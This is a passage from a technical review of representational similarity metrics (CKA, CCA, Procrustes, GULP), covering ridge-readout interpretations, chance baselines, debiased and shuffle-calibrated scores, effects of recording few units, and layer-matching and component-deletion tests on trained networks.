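Xw = P_X z, where P_X = X(XᵀX + cI)⁻¹Xᵀ.

Harvey and colleagues average the error over the inputs, so their penalty λ corresponds to c = nλ. The second network predicts P_Y z. We can measure the agreement between the two predictions by their dot product, zᵀP_XP_Yz, which is the sum of (P_XP_Y)ᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ over all pairs of inputs.

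To average over targets, we draw every zᵢ independently with mean 0 and variance 1. The product zᵢzⱼ then averages 0 when i and j differ and 1 when they are the same. Only the diagonal entries are left, so

average agreement = tr(P_XP_Y).

By the same argument, the squared length of the first network's own prediction averages ‖P_X‖². Dividing by the typical lengths of both predictions gives a score between 0 and 1:

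tr(P_XP_Y) / (‖P_X‖ ‖P_Y‖).

In terms of principal components, P_X is the sum of λᵢ/(λᵢ + c) × uᵢuᵢᵀ. The readout shrinks the part of the target along each pattern uᵢ by the factor λᵢ/(λᵢ + c). Putting these factors into the score gives the ridge CCA formula from the previous section, with c in place of κ.

The two extremes are the same as before. With no penalty, every factor is 1 and tr(P_XP_Y) is the sum of the squared canonical correlations. With a very large penalty, P_X is close to XXᵀ/c, and the c cancels in the normalised score, so the score is close to linear CKA.

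We can follow this on networks A (3u1 and u2) and B (3u1 and u3) with the target (1, 0, 0, 0), which singles out the first input:

| Penalty | Prediction from A | Prediction from B | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | (0.50, 0, 0, −0.50) | (0.50, 0, −0.50, 0) | 0.50 |
| c = 1 | (0.35, 0.10, −0.10, −0.35) | (0.35, 0.10, −0.35, −0.10) | 0.76 |
| c = 9 | (0.15, 0.10, −0.10, −0.15) | (0.15, 0.10, −0.15, −0.10) | 0.96 |
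| c → ∞ | (2.5, 2, −2, −2.5)/c | (2.5, 2, −2.5, −2)/c | 0.988 |

The predictions shrink as c grows, but they also become more alike, because both readouts gradually stop using their faint pattern. The cosine matches the average score here because this target has an equal share of all three patterns. Other targets can give very different results. Readouts from both networks can recover u1, but if the target is u2, the readout from A recovers it while the readout from B predicts zero for every input.

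### What the penalty charges for

A readout needs a weight of ⅓ on the unit 3u1, or a weight of 1 on u2, to produce an output of amplitude 1. A pattern with amplitude 0.01 would need a weight of 100. When c = 0, large weights carry no penalty, so the readout uses the faintest pattern as readily as the strongest, which is the sense in which whitening treats weak and strong directions equally.

The penalty can also be interpreted in terms of noise. Adding independent noise of variance σ² to every activation raises a readout's expected squared error by nσ²‖w‖², which is a ridge penalty with c = nσ². CCA, which has c = 0, therefore compares readouts fitted to exact activations, while a larger c compares readouts fitted to allow for noise. Setting c = 0 is defensible for a trained network, whose activations are usually reproducible, but it assumes that the readout receives those activations without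 noise.

Harvey and colleagues use a more general penalty with two parts, one for the size of the readout's output and one for the size of its weights. In a brain, these would correspond to the energy a readout neuron uses and the resources needed to maintain strong synapses. Penalizing only the output gives CCA, and penalizing only the weights gives linear CKA without taking a limit. When only the weights are penalized, each unit's weight is proportional to its covariance with the target, regardless of the other units' activity. Nine copies of a unit therefore get equal weights and together contribute nine times as much to the prediction as one copy would, which is why duplicating units changes CKA.

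Two years earlier, Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) had built a distance from ridge readouts in *GULP*. Kornblith and colleagues had complained that ridge CCA is hard to interpret and comes with no rule for setting the penalty. Boix-Adserà and colleagues argue that the readouts provide the interpretation, and that varying the penalty is useful because it shows a collection of networks at different resolutions. They scale each representation to a total variance of 1 before computing the distance, so a given penalty means the same thing whatever the units.

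GULP is defined as the largest difference between two networks' predictions over all targets of limited size, but its formula, ‖P_X − P_Y‖², gives the average squared difference over random targets. The formula sums the squared eigenvalues of P_X − P_Y, whereas the worst case depends only on the largest. For A and B with no penalty, the eigenvalues are 1 and −1, so the formula gives 2 while the worst case is 1. It is safer to read GULP as an average that is also an upper bound on the worst case.

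Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested GULP on 37 image classifiers. They gave 5,000 photographs random labels, fitted a ridge readout to each network and compared the networks' predictions on 3,000 other photographs. For every penalty they tried, GULP with that same penalty ranked the differences in prediction best, ahead of CKA, CCA and PWCCA, as expected from the algebra. In preliminary experiments, GULP failed to show this advantage with logistic regression, a common method for predicting categories.

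Small penalties also make the distance harder to estimate. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove an upper bound on the estimation error that is proportional to 1/(λ³√n), where λ is the penalty and n is the number of inputs. Halving λ makes the bound eight times as large, and offsetting that increase takes 64 times as many inputs. The true error may be much smaller than the bound.

### Procrustes distance and disagreement between readouts

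The nuclear norm doesn't fit this scheme, because no choice of penalty turns the average agreement into Procrustes similarity. Harvey and colleagues bound how far the two can differ. Their result covers any of the penalties above if we transform both networks to match the penalty before computing the Procrustes distance. The simplest case is the readout behind linear CKA.

Scale X and Y to Frobenius norm 1, so that the readouts predict XXᵀz and YYᵀz. Let D² be the average squared difference between these predictions, which equals ‖XXᵀ − YYᵀ‖². We also need to know how many directions the disagreement is spread over. The participation ratio measures this:

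R = (sum of |δᵢ|)² / (sum of δᵢ²),

where the δᵢ are the eigenvalues of XXᵀ − YYᵀ. If k of them have the same size and the rest are zero, R is k. With T = D√R/2, the limits on the Procrustes similarity s are

1 − T ≤ s ≤ √(1 − T²).

The 101-component networks (one component of variance 10, a hundred of variance 1) show what R does.

| What the networks share | D | R | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
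| Only the large component | 0.129 | 200 | 0.09 |
| Only the hundred small components | 0.129 | 2 | 0.91 |

On average, the readouts disagree by the same amount in both rows. In the first row, the disagreement consists of small differences along 200 directions, which the nuclear norm sums. In the second, it is concentrated in two directions.

The eigenvalues δᵢ sum to zero, so R is at least 2 and D² is at most 2(1 − s²). A high Procrustes similarity therefore guarantees a small D, but a small D guarantees a high Procrustes similarity only when R is small. Harvey and colleagues conclude that Procrustes distance is the stricter measure, and they present this as a formal version of Cloos and colleagues' finding that high Procrustes similarity implied high CKA.

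The guarantee is weaker than that, because D is an absolute difference and CKA is a relative one. When a network's variance is spread over many components, its predictions are short. In the earlier example, two networks share ten thousand components of variance 1 but each have their own component of variance 100. Their Procrustes similarity is 0.99 and D is only 0.014, as the limits require. But the typical length of each network's prediction is also 0.014, and their CKA is 0.5.

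We can also apply the participation ratio to a single network's Gram matrix to measure the network's effective dimension. A has two dimensions but an effective dimension of 100/82 = 1.22, and each 101-component network has an effective dimension of 60.5. Harvey and colleagues relate this measure to the effective number of shared dimensions, an index that Giaffar and colleagues proposed in 2024. The index equals linear CKA multiplied by the square root of the product of the two effective dimensions. Like CKA, it can't distinguish the two rows of the table. It is about 30 in both, although the networks share one component in the first row and a hundred in the second.

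### Random targets and real tasks

All of these results average over random targets. Such a target gives unrelated values to two nearly identical photographs, which most real tasks would treat alike. Linear readouts also fit random targets poorly. With 512 units and 10,000 inputs, an unpenalised readout captures only about 5% of a random target's variance (512/10,000), even on the inputs used to fit it.

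The average can be misleading for a particular task, as our small networks show. A and B have a CKA of 0.988, but if the task depends on u2, a linear readout can recover all of it from A and none of it from B. A and C (3u3 and u2) have a CKA of 0.012, yet if the next layer reads only u2, both networks can produce the same output. *Contravariance Theory* proves that two networks can compute the same function and match exactly under the paper's weaker definition of alignment while their linear CKA is arbitrarily close to zero.

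Cloos and colleagues produced the opposite failure by adjusting random noise until it scored close to 1 against electrode recordings from monkeys. As they adjusted it, they tested what a classifier could decode from it. In one experiment, the monkeys judged either the colour or the motion of a field of dots. When the researchers optimised for CKA, the classifier never identified which of the two the monkey was attending to as accurately as it did from the recordings. This shows that a high CKA score can accompany less accurate decoding, but not how often that happens in trained networks. Data optimised for a score may exploit its weaknesses in ways that trained networks don't.

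Agreement between the two readouts also varies with the target. Harvey and colleagues show that, for targets of length 1, the best and worst agreement are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of (P_XP_Y + P_YP_X)/2. The worst can be negative, which means that the two readouts partly contradict each other on some targets. For example, if each network has a single unit and the two units have a correlation of 0.5, the average agreement over random targets without a penalty is 0.25, but agreement on individual targets of length 1 ranges from −0.125 to 0.375.

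If we know the tasks of interest, we can average over those instead. For targets z with the table of average products K_z = E[zzᵀ], the average agreement is tr(P_XK_zP_Y). Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2025), in *Constructing Representational Similarity Metrics Through Linear Decoding*, tried this with brain data. Each target was the responses of one voxel (a small volume in the brain scan) to 1,000 photographs, and all the voxels came from one person's V4, a visual area of the brain. They compared 56 trained and untrained image networks and several other people's V4 on these targets. Among the trained networks, the clusters looked similar to those from CKA. This suggests CKA can be a reasonable summary when the tasks are varied, though the comparison rests on two-dimensional maps and a single set of targets.

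The researchers also searched for the target on which AlexNet, an early image classifier, agreed least with one person's V4. The target they found appeared to sort the photographs partly by colour and by content. Such a target may be more informative than the score because it shows what the two systems disagree about.

Restricting the comparison to linear readouts is also a choice. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) argue that similarity always depends on which readouts are allowed. For example, linear readouts of u1 and u2 have nothing in common with those of u3, but a readout that can multiply units would recover u3 exactly. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) says that the readout view clarifies the scope of these metrics, but that none of them is well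 suited to representations on strongly curved surfaces.

Almudévar and Ortega also prove that two networks with exactly the same information about the input have the same information about any task that is a function of the input. The converse is false, because two networks can have the same information about a task while discarding different details irrelevant to it. The theorem requires exact equality, so it doesn't imply that two networks with a CKA of 0.95 have nearly the same information about a task.

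### Readable directions that a network doesn't use

Even when the task is of interest, the analyst fits the readout, and the network's later layers may not use the direction it relies on. Researchers test whether they do by intervening, for instance by replacing some activations with those from another input and checking whether the output changes.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) compared what probes could decode with what affected the answer in vision transformers trained to count objects. These networks divide an image into patches and represent each one by a token. In the final layer, probes could decode the count accurately from the objects' tokens, but replacing those tokens did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. A comparison of readouts would therefore have given weight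 to final-layer information that did not affect the answer and missed much of what did affect it in the middle layers.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar mismatch in a language model. The researchers split the model's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, then ranked the features by how strongly a probe relied on them and, separately, by how much they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Many of the features that the probe relied on did not drive the model's answer.

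Penalising large weights may reduce the problem. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compared ordinary regression probes, ridge probes and directions found by distributed alignment search, which looks for a direction whose value can be swapped between inputs to change the output as expected. Ordinary regression could decode the target, but intervening on its directions did not have the expected effects. The ridge directions were close to those found by intervention, possibly because even an unused direction covaries with the target by chance in a finite sample, and an unpenalised readout can magnify that covariance. This can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary regression also failed on a small transformer when every possible input was used. The result favours c > 0 over the c = 0 of CCA, but it concerns individual readouts and doesn't establish how large c should be when comparing whole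 representations.

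## Simulations with known answers: sample size, width and chance similarity

We don't know in advance how similar the representations of two trained networks should be, but in a simulation we can set the similarity ourselves. We can draw two activation matrices independently, so that any score well above zero is an error, or give them a shared signal of known strength and check whether the metric recovers it. Such tests show that most spectral metrics give unrelated activations high scores when there are few inputs relative to the width of the layers. They also show that metrics can score related representations too low when an analyst can record only some of a network's units.

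### Why unrelated activations don't score zero

Suppose two networks are independent, and every unit has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the other units in its own network. The true covariance between a unit in one network and a unit in the other is zero, but the covariance we compute from n inputs almost never is. These errors average out to zero, but linear CKA sums their squares, which can't cancel because they are never negative.

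Gröger and colleagues calculate how large the sum is. Let x and y list the activations of one unit from each network, and let H be the centring matrix. The sample covariance is xᵀHy/(n − 1). Averaging (xᵀHy)² over y replaces yyᵀ with the identity matrix, and averaging over x then leaves tr(HH) = tr(H) = n − 1. The squared covariance therefore averages (n − 1)/(n − 1)², or 1/(n − 1). The cross-covariance matrix C has d_x × d_y entries, one for each pair of units, so

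average of ‖C‖² = d_x d_y / (n − 1).

For linear CKA we also need the divisor. Take Gaussian activations and the same width d in both networks. Each network's own covariance matrix has d diagonal entries, whose squares average 1 + 2/(n − 1), and d(d − 1) other entries, whose squares average 1/(n − 1). They add up to d(n + d)/(n − 1). Dividing the average numerator, d²/(n − 1), by this gives

null baseline ≈ d / (n + d).

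That is 0.11 when the width is an eighth of the number of inputs, 0.50 when the two are equal and 0.89 when the width is eight times as large. These figures are calculated, not measured, and use a ratio of averages to approximate the average of a ratio, which works well when n and d are large.

*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for unequal widths, √[d_x d_y / ((n + d_x)(n + d_y))]. We can apply it to a test in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024), which compared a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random matrices of 10 to 250,000 columns. The formula predicts that CKA rises from 0.07 to 0.71 over this range. It can't go much higher while one width stays at 1,024,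 because both widths have to grow for the score to approach 1.

Real activations have unequal variances, which changes the baseline. Suppose we shuffle the inputs of the second network in every possible way and average the results. Its centred Gram matrix L then averages tr(L)H/(n − 1), so the numerator of CKA averages tr(K)tr(L)/(n − 1), while the divisor stays the same. The average score over all shuffles is therefore exactly

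√(R_x R_y) / (n − 1),

where R_x and R_y are the effective dimensions of the two networks on these inputs, as defined in the previous section. For example, the 101-component networks (one component of variance 10 and a hundred of variance 1) have an effective dimension of 60.5. Their baseline is 0.06 with 1,001 inputs and 0.30 with 201.

Extra width raises the baseline only if it adds effective dimensions, so a very wide layer with a few dominant directions may have a low baseline. In practice, wider layers often have more effective dimensions. Gröger and colleagues compared vision networks of different widths from the DINOv2 and AugReg families on 1,024 images. The threshold for chance similarity rose with the combined width of the two networks (correlation 0.88).

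Procrustes similarity has a higher baseline than CKA because it doesn't square the small chance covariances. For unrelated Gaussian data whose width d is well below the number of inputs n, random matrix theory gives a baseline of about 0.85√(d/n), or 0.30 when d = n/8. Gröger and colleagues give the Procrustes baseline as order d/n, the same as CKA's, but this understates the baseline for narrow layers.

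### Width also inflates real similarity

The same error affects networks that do have something in common. Gröger and colleagues prove this with a simple model. For each input, they draw three independent Gaussian vectors u, v and w of length d, and set

x = √ρ u + √(1 − ρ) v and y = √ρ u + √(1 − ρ) w.

Each unit of the first network then has a correlation of ρ with its counterpart in the second and is independent of the rest. With unlimited inputs, linear CKA would be ρ².

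As d grows with n fixed, random vectors become almost orthogonal, so the dot product of two different inputs becomes small relative to an input's dot product with itself. Each Gram matrix, divided by d, approaches the identity matrix. After centring, both approach H, so CKA tends to 1 whatever the value of ρ. We saw a similar effect with the RBF kernel at a very small bandwidth.

We can find out how fast this happens by repeating the earlier calculation with ρ included:

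CKA ≈ (nρ² + d) / (n + d).

This is a weighted average of the true score ρ² and 1, and the weight on 1 is the null baseline d/(n + d).

| Width | True CKA 0 | True CKA 0.25 | True CKA 0.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = n/8 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| d = n | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| d = 8n | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

In the last row, a true difference of 0.64 shrinks to 0.07. A ranking of networks by raw CKA could then easily reflect differences in effective dimension rather than in what the networks share.

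### How the metrics behave on random data

Gröger and colleagues simulated unrelated networks with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 units. They drew the activations from Gaussian distributions and from the heavier-tailed Laplace and Student-t distributions. Raw CKA rose with the ratio of units to inputs (d/n), as the algebra predicts, and the heavier tails made little difference. For Gaussian data, the formula gives baselines from 0.03 to 0.94 across these sizes.

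CCA behaves differently because whitening fixes the variances. Centring the data from n inputs leaves n − 1 dimensions, and two unrelated d-dimensional subspaces of that space have squared canonical correlations that average d/(n − 1). For two unrelated layers of 512 units on 1,000 inputs, this average is 0.51, compared with 0.34 for linear CKA.

In the simulations, the mean canonical correlation peaked when d was close to n and then fell in proportion to n/d. The fall probably comes from the averaging rather than from an improvement in the metric. Once d reaches n − 1, all n − 1 available correlations equal 1, and dividing their sum by d gives (n − 1)/d. With 128 inputs and 2,048 units, that is 0.06, even though CCA has matched the two networks perfectly. PWCCA gives no weight to the missing directions, so it stays near 1 once d exceeds n.

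SVCCA scores hardly changed with width, because the simulations first reduced every network to a small, fixed number of dimensions. The usual rule of keeping 99% of the variance wouldn't have kept the scores from changing with width here. Random data spread their variance over almost all directions, so the rule would keep nearly all of them.

For comparison, the researchers tested mutual nearest neighbours, a metric that measures the fraction of each input's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks. Its baseline is k/(n − 1), which is about 0.01 for ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, and doesn't depend on width.

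### Leaving out each input's match with itself

One remedy is to remove the terms that cause the error. Before centring, the numerator of CKA is the sum of KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ over all pairs of inputs. For unrelated networks with zero-mean activations, the terms with i ≠ j average zero. The n terms KᵢᵢLᵢᵢ are each a product of two squared lengths, so they are positive and supply the whole baseline. They compare each input only with itself, so they don't show whether the networks are alike.

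Deleting the diagonals of the centred Gram matrices removes nearly all of the baseline. This gives the modified RV coefficient, which Smilde and colleagues proposed in 2008. About 1/n of the baseline remains, because the mean we subtract from each input includes that input.

Song and colleagues removed this remainder too, with an unbiased estimator of HSIC, the numerator of kernel CKA. Let K̃ and L̃ be the uncentred kernel tables with their diagonals set to zero, and let **1** be a column of ones. The estimator is

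HSICᵤ = [tr(K̃L̃) + (**1**ᵀK̃**1**)(**1**ᵀL̃**1**) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(**1**ᵀK̃L̃**1**) / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)).

The formula comes from multiplying out the double centring, which gives products that involve two, three or four inputs. The estimator averages each kind of product only over sets of different inputs. The estimator's average over repeated samples equals the true HSIC. Using it in both the numerator and the divisor of CKA gives debiased CKA, which can be slightly negative.

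In the test by Murphy and colleagues, debiased CKA and the modified RV coefficient stayed near zero at every width. The researchers then compared two image classifiers with brain recordings of people looking at photographs. As a control, they shuffled the recordings so they no longer matched the photographs. Ordinary CKA gave shuffled and unshuffled functional MRI scans almost the same scores. It gave equal scores to shuffled and unshuffled recordings from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields. Debiased CKA gave zero to all shuffled data and small positive scores to the correctly matched MRI scans. It also recovered a known pattern, in which early visual areas resemble early network layers and later areas resemble later layers.

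Murphy and colleagues suggest that ordinary CKA partly detects a general structure of brain data, because shuffled recordings and random numbers scored differently. A difference in effective dimension is a simpler explanation. Shuffling leaves effective dimension unchanged, so the baseline stays the same. Random numbers drawn separately for every unit are uncorrelated between units, so their effective dimension is much higher, which raises the baseline. Giving the random numbers the same means and standard deviations as the recordings didn't change the scores, as we would expect, because the units were still uncorrelated.

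### Calibrating by shuffling

The unbiased estimator works only for metrics based on HSIC. Gröger and colleagues propose a method that works for any metric with a known maximum, which we take to be 1 here:

1. Compute the score s for the correctly matched inputs.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, recompute the score, and repeat this K times.
3. Put s and the K shuffled scores in order, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ. With K = 200, this is the 191st of 201 scores.
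4. Report the calibrated score, (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.
5. Report the p-value, (1 + the number of shuffled scores that are at least s)/(K + 1).

The p-value bounds how often unrelated networks would produce a score that extreme. With 200 shuffles, it can't be lower than 1/201, or about 0.005. The researchers recommend at least 200. For CKA, a shuffle only reorders an already computed Gram matrix, so 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an older graphics card. CCA and Procrustes similarity need a new decomposition for every shuffle.

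The rescaling in step 4 moves the zero point and also brings the score close to the true CKA. In the model with a shared signal, CKA is about (nρ² + d)/(n + d) and the baseline is d/(n + d). If τ equals the baseline, the calibrated score is ρ², the true CKA. In practice τ is a little higher, so the calibrated score is slightly too low. This helps explain why calibrated and debiased CKA agreed closely when Gröger and colleagues compared them on simulated data.

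Calibration also kept false positives at or below the intended 5%. In simulations with a shared signal and increasing noise, raw CKA stayed at about 0.4 to 0.6 even when the noise was much stronger than the signal, while calibrated CKA fell to almost zero. But a calibrated score of zero doesn't prove that two networks have nothing in common, because a weak signal can also fall below the threshold.

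A debiased score can still be high by chance. Our small networks A (3u1 and u2) and B (3u1 and u3) have a debiased CKA of 0.979, close to their ordinary CKA of 0.988. But 8 of the 24 possible orderings of the four inputs give an ordinary CKA of at least 0.988, so the p-value is about one third. Debiasing makes the average score over all shuffles zero, but it doesn't measure how widely the scores vary around that average.

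The two corrections can give opposite answers. The two networks that shared nothing except a huge activation on the same one of 1,000 tokens had an ordinary CKA of 0.988. Debiased CKA leaves out that token's match with itself and falls to about 0. Calibrated CKA stays at about 0.99, because nearly every shuffle separates the two huge activations and gives a very low score. The match isn't due to chance pairing, but a single token is poor evidence of how the networks would compare on other text. With a second such token, debiased CKA would also be about 0.99, so neither correction replaces checking for massive activations.

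Both methods also assume that the inputs are independent, but tokens from the same text or frames from the same video are not. Shuffling them freely breaks up these groups, which can make the range of chance scores look too narrow. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles instead, such as exchanging whole blocks of inputs.

### Searching for the best pair of layers

Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two networks with 128 layers each give 16,384 pairs. The highest of many chance scores is larger than a typical one, so deeper networks can look more similar just because there are more pairs. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for M pairs, the expected maximum exceeds the mean by at most a constant times σ√(log M), where σ describes the spread of the chance scores. This bound holds even if the pairs aren't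 independent.

In simulations of networks with 2 to 128 unrelated layers, and widths eight times the number of inputs, the highest raw CKA increased with depth. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum did not fix this. Two 128-layer networks have 16,384 pairs, and if each has a 5% chance of exceeding its threshold, about 820 will exceed it by chance. The analyst has to calibrate the maximum itself, by applying the same shuffle to all layers of one network, recording the highest score, and repeating this to get a threshold.

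For Gaussian layers like these, taking the highest score inflates CKA only slightly. The standard deviation of CKA between unrelated layers is about √2/(n + d), or 0.00015 with 1,024 inputs and 8,192 units. Even the highest of 16,384 scores should exceed the mean of 0.89 by less than 0.001. The search may matter more in real networks, where layers differ in effective dimension, because the highest score then tends to come from the pairs with the highest baselines.

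### Recording only some of the units

So far, we have assumed that we can observe every unit. That is normally true of artificial networks, but neuroscientists record only a tiny fraction of the neurons in a brain area. Kang and colleagues find that recording so few neurons causes the opposite error, making CCA and CKA systematically understate the similarity of the full populations.

They explain the error through the principal components. With few recorded units, the components of the sample are mixtures of the true ones. Strong components are nearly unchanged, but a component below a certain strength spreads over many others, which they call delocalization. A match between two populations along a weak component then no longer contributes to the score.

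A small sample can reverse a ranking of models. In one simulation, Model 1 matched a simulated brain on its three strongest components, and Model 2 matched it on the next three. Model 2 had the higher ten-component SVCCA score when compared with the full population. With 30 recorded units and 200 inputs, Model 1 scored higher because its components were easier to recover.

Chun and colleagues derive the size of the error for CKA. It comes from the divisor, which compares a network with itself and so includes the covariance of each unit with itself. The numerator has no such terms when the two networks have different units. If γ is the effective dimension of both full populations and we record Q units from each, debiased CKA is about

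true CKA / (1 + (γ − 1)/Q).

In one simulation, the populations were identical and had 300 dimensions. With 200 recorded units, the formula gives a score of 0.40 instead of 1, and using more inputs can't correct this.

The formula shows that the error multiplies the true score, so a test on random matrices, where the true score is zero, can't detect it. Murphy and colleagues relied on such a test when they took near-zero scores as evidence that debiased CKA no longer depends on the number of units.

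Chun and colleagues solve this by leaving out each unit's covariance with itself, just as the unbiased estimator leaves out each input's match with itself. They tested this on recordings from two monkeys. To have a known answer with real data, they split the electrodes in one brain area of one animal into two separate groups, which should have a similarity of 1 on average. Ordinary and debiased CKA were far too low and depended on the number of electrodes, while the new estimator came close to 1.

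The correction changed the interpretation of comparisons with image networks. The networks matched area IT, a late stage of visual processing, less well than V1, an early one. But the corrected similarity between the two monkeys was also lower in IT, at about 0.3 against 0.6 in V1. Relative to the similarity between the monkeys, the networks matched both areas about equally well.

Kang and colleagues correct the components instead. They assume that the variances of the true components follow a power law and estimate its exponent from the recorded units. They then calculate how much each component is expected to have mixed with the others, and search for the true overlaps that best explain the observed ones. In simulations with a true similarity of 1, the method gave scores close to 1 with only about 20 units. They also applied it to 20 of 103 recorded neurons from V2, another visual area.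 The corrected similarities to a set of models were consistently higher than the raw ones, but the true values are unknown. The method also requires that the recorded units behave like random combinations of the full population, and that averaging over repeated trials has removed most of the noise.

Even the best of these corrections leaves some error in CKA, because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is generally biased. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove that neither CKA nor the squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator. They don't recommend any single metric, but they show that the squared distance between two centred kernels has an unbiased estimator if we divide each kernel by its number of units and skip the normalisation. The estimator's variance shrinks as the numbers of inputs and units grow, at a rate that doesn't depend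 on the dimension of the inputs. However, this distance changes when we rescale either network's activations.

Xiong and colleagues also object that shuffled baselines don't account for biased sampling of inputs or units. They are clearly right about units, because every shuffle uses the same recorded units and so can't show that others are missing. The objection seems less serious for inputs, since calibration recovered the true CKA in the simple model above.

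### Simulations that disagree about the right answer

For an artificial network, correcting for missing units makes sense if we treat the units as a sample of those that the same kind of network might have learned. If we only want to compare two particular layers as they stand, no units are missing, so no correction is needed.

Two studies chose opposite correct answers for similar simulations. Gröger and colleagues simulated pairs of unrelated random networks that received the same inputs, including networks that computed only random weighted sums. They considered the similarity between the networks spurious, and calibrated CKA stayed at zero. Chun and colleagues also used random weighted sums of shared inputs, but set the true CKA to 1 because, with infinitely many such units, both networks would preserve the same distances between inputs.

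If the inputs have k independent dimensions of equal variance and two untrained networks have d units each, their linear CKA with unlimited inputs is about d/(d + k). It is near 0 when k is much larger than d and near 1 when d is much larger than k. The networks arrange the inputs more alike as they grow wider, and this is not an effect of having too few inputs. Whether it counts as similarity depends on whether we are asking how the networks arrange the inputs or what training has produced.

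More data can't show which metric to use. Even with unlimited inputs and every unit recorded, CKA and Procrustes similarity would still give the 101-component networks different scores, and neither score would be wrong. To choose between them, we need to know what the components do in a trained network.

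## Controlled tests on trained networks

We usually don't know how similar two trained networks are, so researchers construct cases where one answer seems clearly right. They train copies of one network from different starting weights, damage a representation step by step, move a few points, or train groups of networks on different data. Each test assumes something about what should count as similar, and which metric does best depends on that assumption.

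### Matching layers between copies

Kornblith and colleagues introduced the layer-matching test in 2019. For a given layer in one copy of a network, a metric succeeds if it rates the layer at the same depth in another copy as the most similar. The assumption is that each layer has roughly the same function in every trained copy. They used ten copies of a ten-layer CIFAR-10 classifier, each with nine candidate layers excluding the output layer, so guessing would succeed about 11% of the time.

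| Metric | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |

For SVCCA they also tried other variance thresholds than the usual 99%, but none revealed the layer structure.

A result of 1.4% is far worse than guessing, so mean CCA must have systematically scored the wrong layers higher. Width is a likely cause. If we flatten the grids, the first layer of this network has 32 × 32 × 16 = 16,384 units, while the last hidden layer has 64. On the 50,000 training images, the mean squared correlation between those 64 units and an unrelated layer of 16,384 units would average about 0.33. With an unrelated layer of 64 units, it would average about 0.001. The widest layers therefore have a higher baseline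 score when compared with any other layer. If so, CCA failed because the layers differed so much in width, and not necessarily because it gives weak directions the same weight as strong ones.

The researchers' other experiment helps distinguish between the two explanations. They repeated the test on the ten translation models from the discussion of whitening, using 75,804 tokens. All layers in these models have the same width. Each model has 12 sublayers, so guessing would succeed about 8% of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct matches at four successive points inside each sublayer.

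| Metric | After normalisation | After scaling each unit | After attention or feed-forward step | After adding the sublayer's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| PWCCA | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
| Linear CKA | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| RBF CKA, ℓ = 0.4 × median | 92.3 | 96.5 | 89.1 | 98.1 |

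All the metrics did far better than chance, and Kornblith and colleagues concluded that all of them passed. Linear CKA beat the mean squared correlation at only one of the four points and had a lower average (83% against 92%). If layer matching inherently favoured metrics that weight directions by variance, linear CKA should have kept its lead here.

The test may still favour such metrics more subtly, because a metric passes if it concentrates on what the copies have in common and ignores the rest. Kornblith and colleagues observed that the large principal components are similar across copies, so a metric that depends mostly on those components can match every layer correctly even if the copies differ in everything else. Passing the test is therefore good evidence that a metric can find corresponding layers, but weak evidence that its score measures how much two layers share.

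### Deleting components and changing seeds

Ding and colleagues wanted a test that didn't depend on such intuitions. They asked for specificity and sensitivity, two terms borrowed from statistics. A specific metric is unaffected by changes that don't matter, and a sensitive one detects changes that do. They first ran one simple experiment for each property on BERT, an early transformer language model.

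To test specificity, they compared copies of BERT trained from different random seeds, which determine the starting weights among other things, and averaged the results over five pairs of copies. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one copy was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer in its own network. CKA did better, with the other copy's layer 7 closer than layers 4 or 10 of the same network. Procrustes distance was in between, and distinguished layers only when they were four or five layers apart.

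To test sensitivity, they took BERT's last layer, which has 768 units, and deleted its principal components one at a time, starting with those that explained the least variance. After each deletion, they trained a linear probe to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They counted the damage as detectable by a metric once the distance from the original representation exceeded the distance, on the same metric, between representations from two networks trained with different random seeds.

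| Metric | Components deleted before detection | Components left | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97% | about 23 | 63% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | about 115 | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | about 346 | 75% |

The probe was 80% accurate on the undamaged layer, compared with 50% for guessing. By the time CKA detected the damage, the probe had lost more than half of that 30-point advantage.

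We can work out how the scores fall. A damaged copy that keeps only the largest components shares them exactly with the original, so

CKA = √[(sum of λᵢ² over the kept components) / (sum of all λᵢ²)]

Procrustes similarity = √[(sum of λᵢ over the kept components) / (sum of all λᵢ)].

For the network with one component of variance 10 and a hundred of variance 1, deleting fifty of the small components lowers CKA to 0.87 and Procrustes similarity to 0.74. Deleting all hundred lowers them to 0.71 and 0.30. CKA falls more slowly because it squares the variances. The experiment also shows that the small components in BERT contain information a probe can use, and that deleting them lowers CKA less than changing the seed does.

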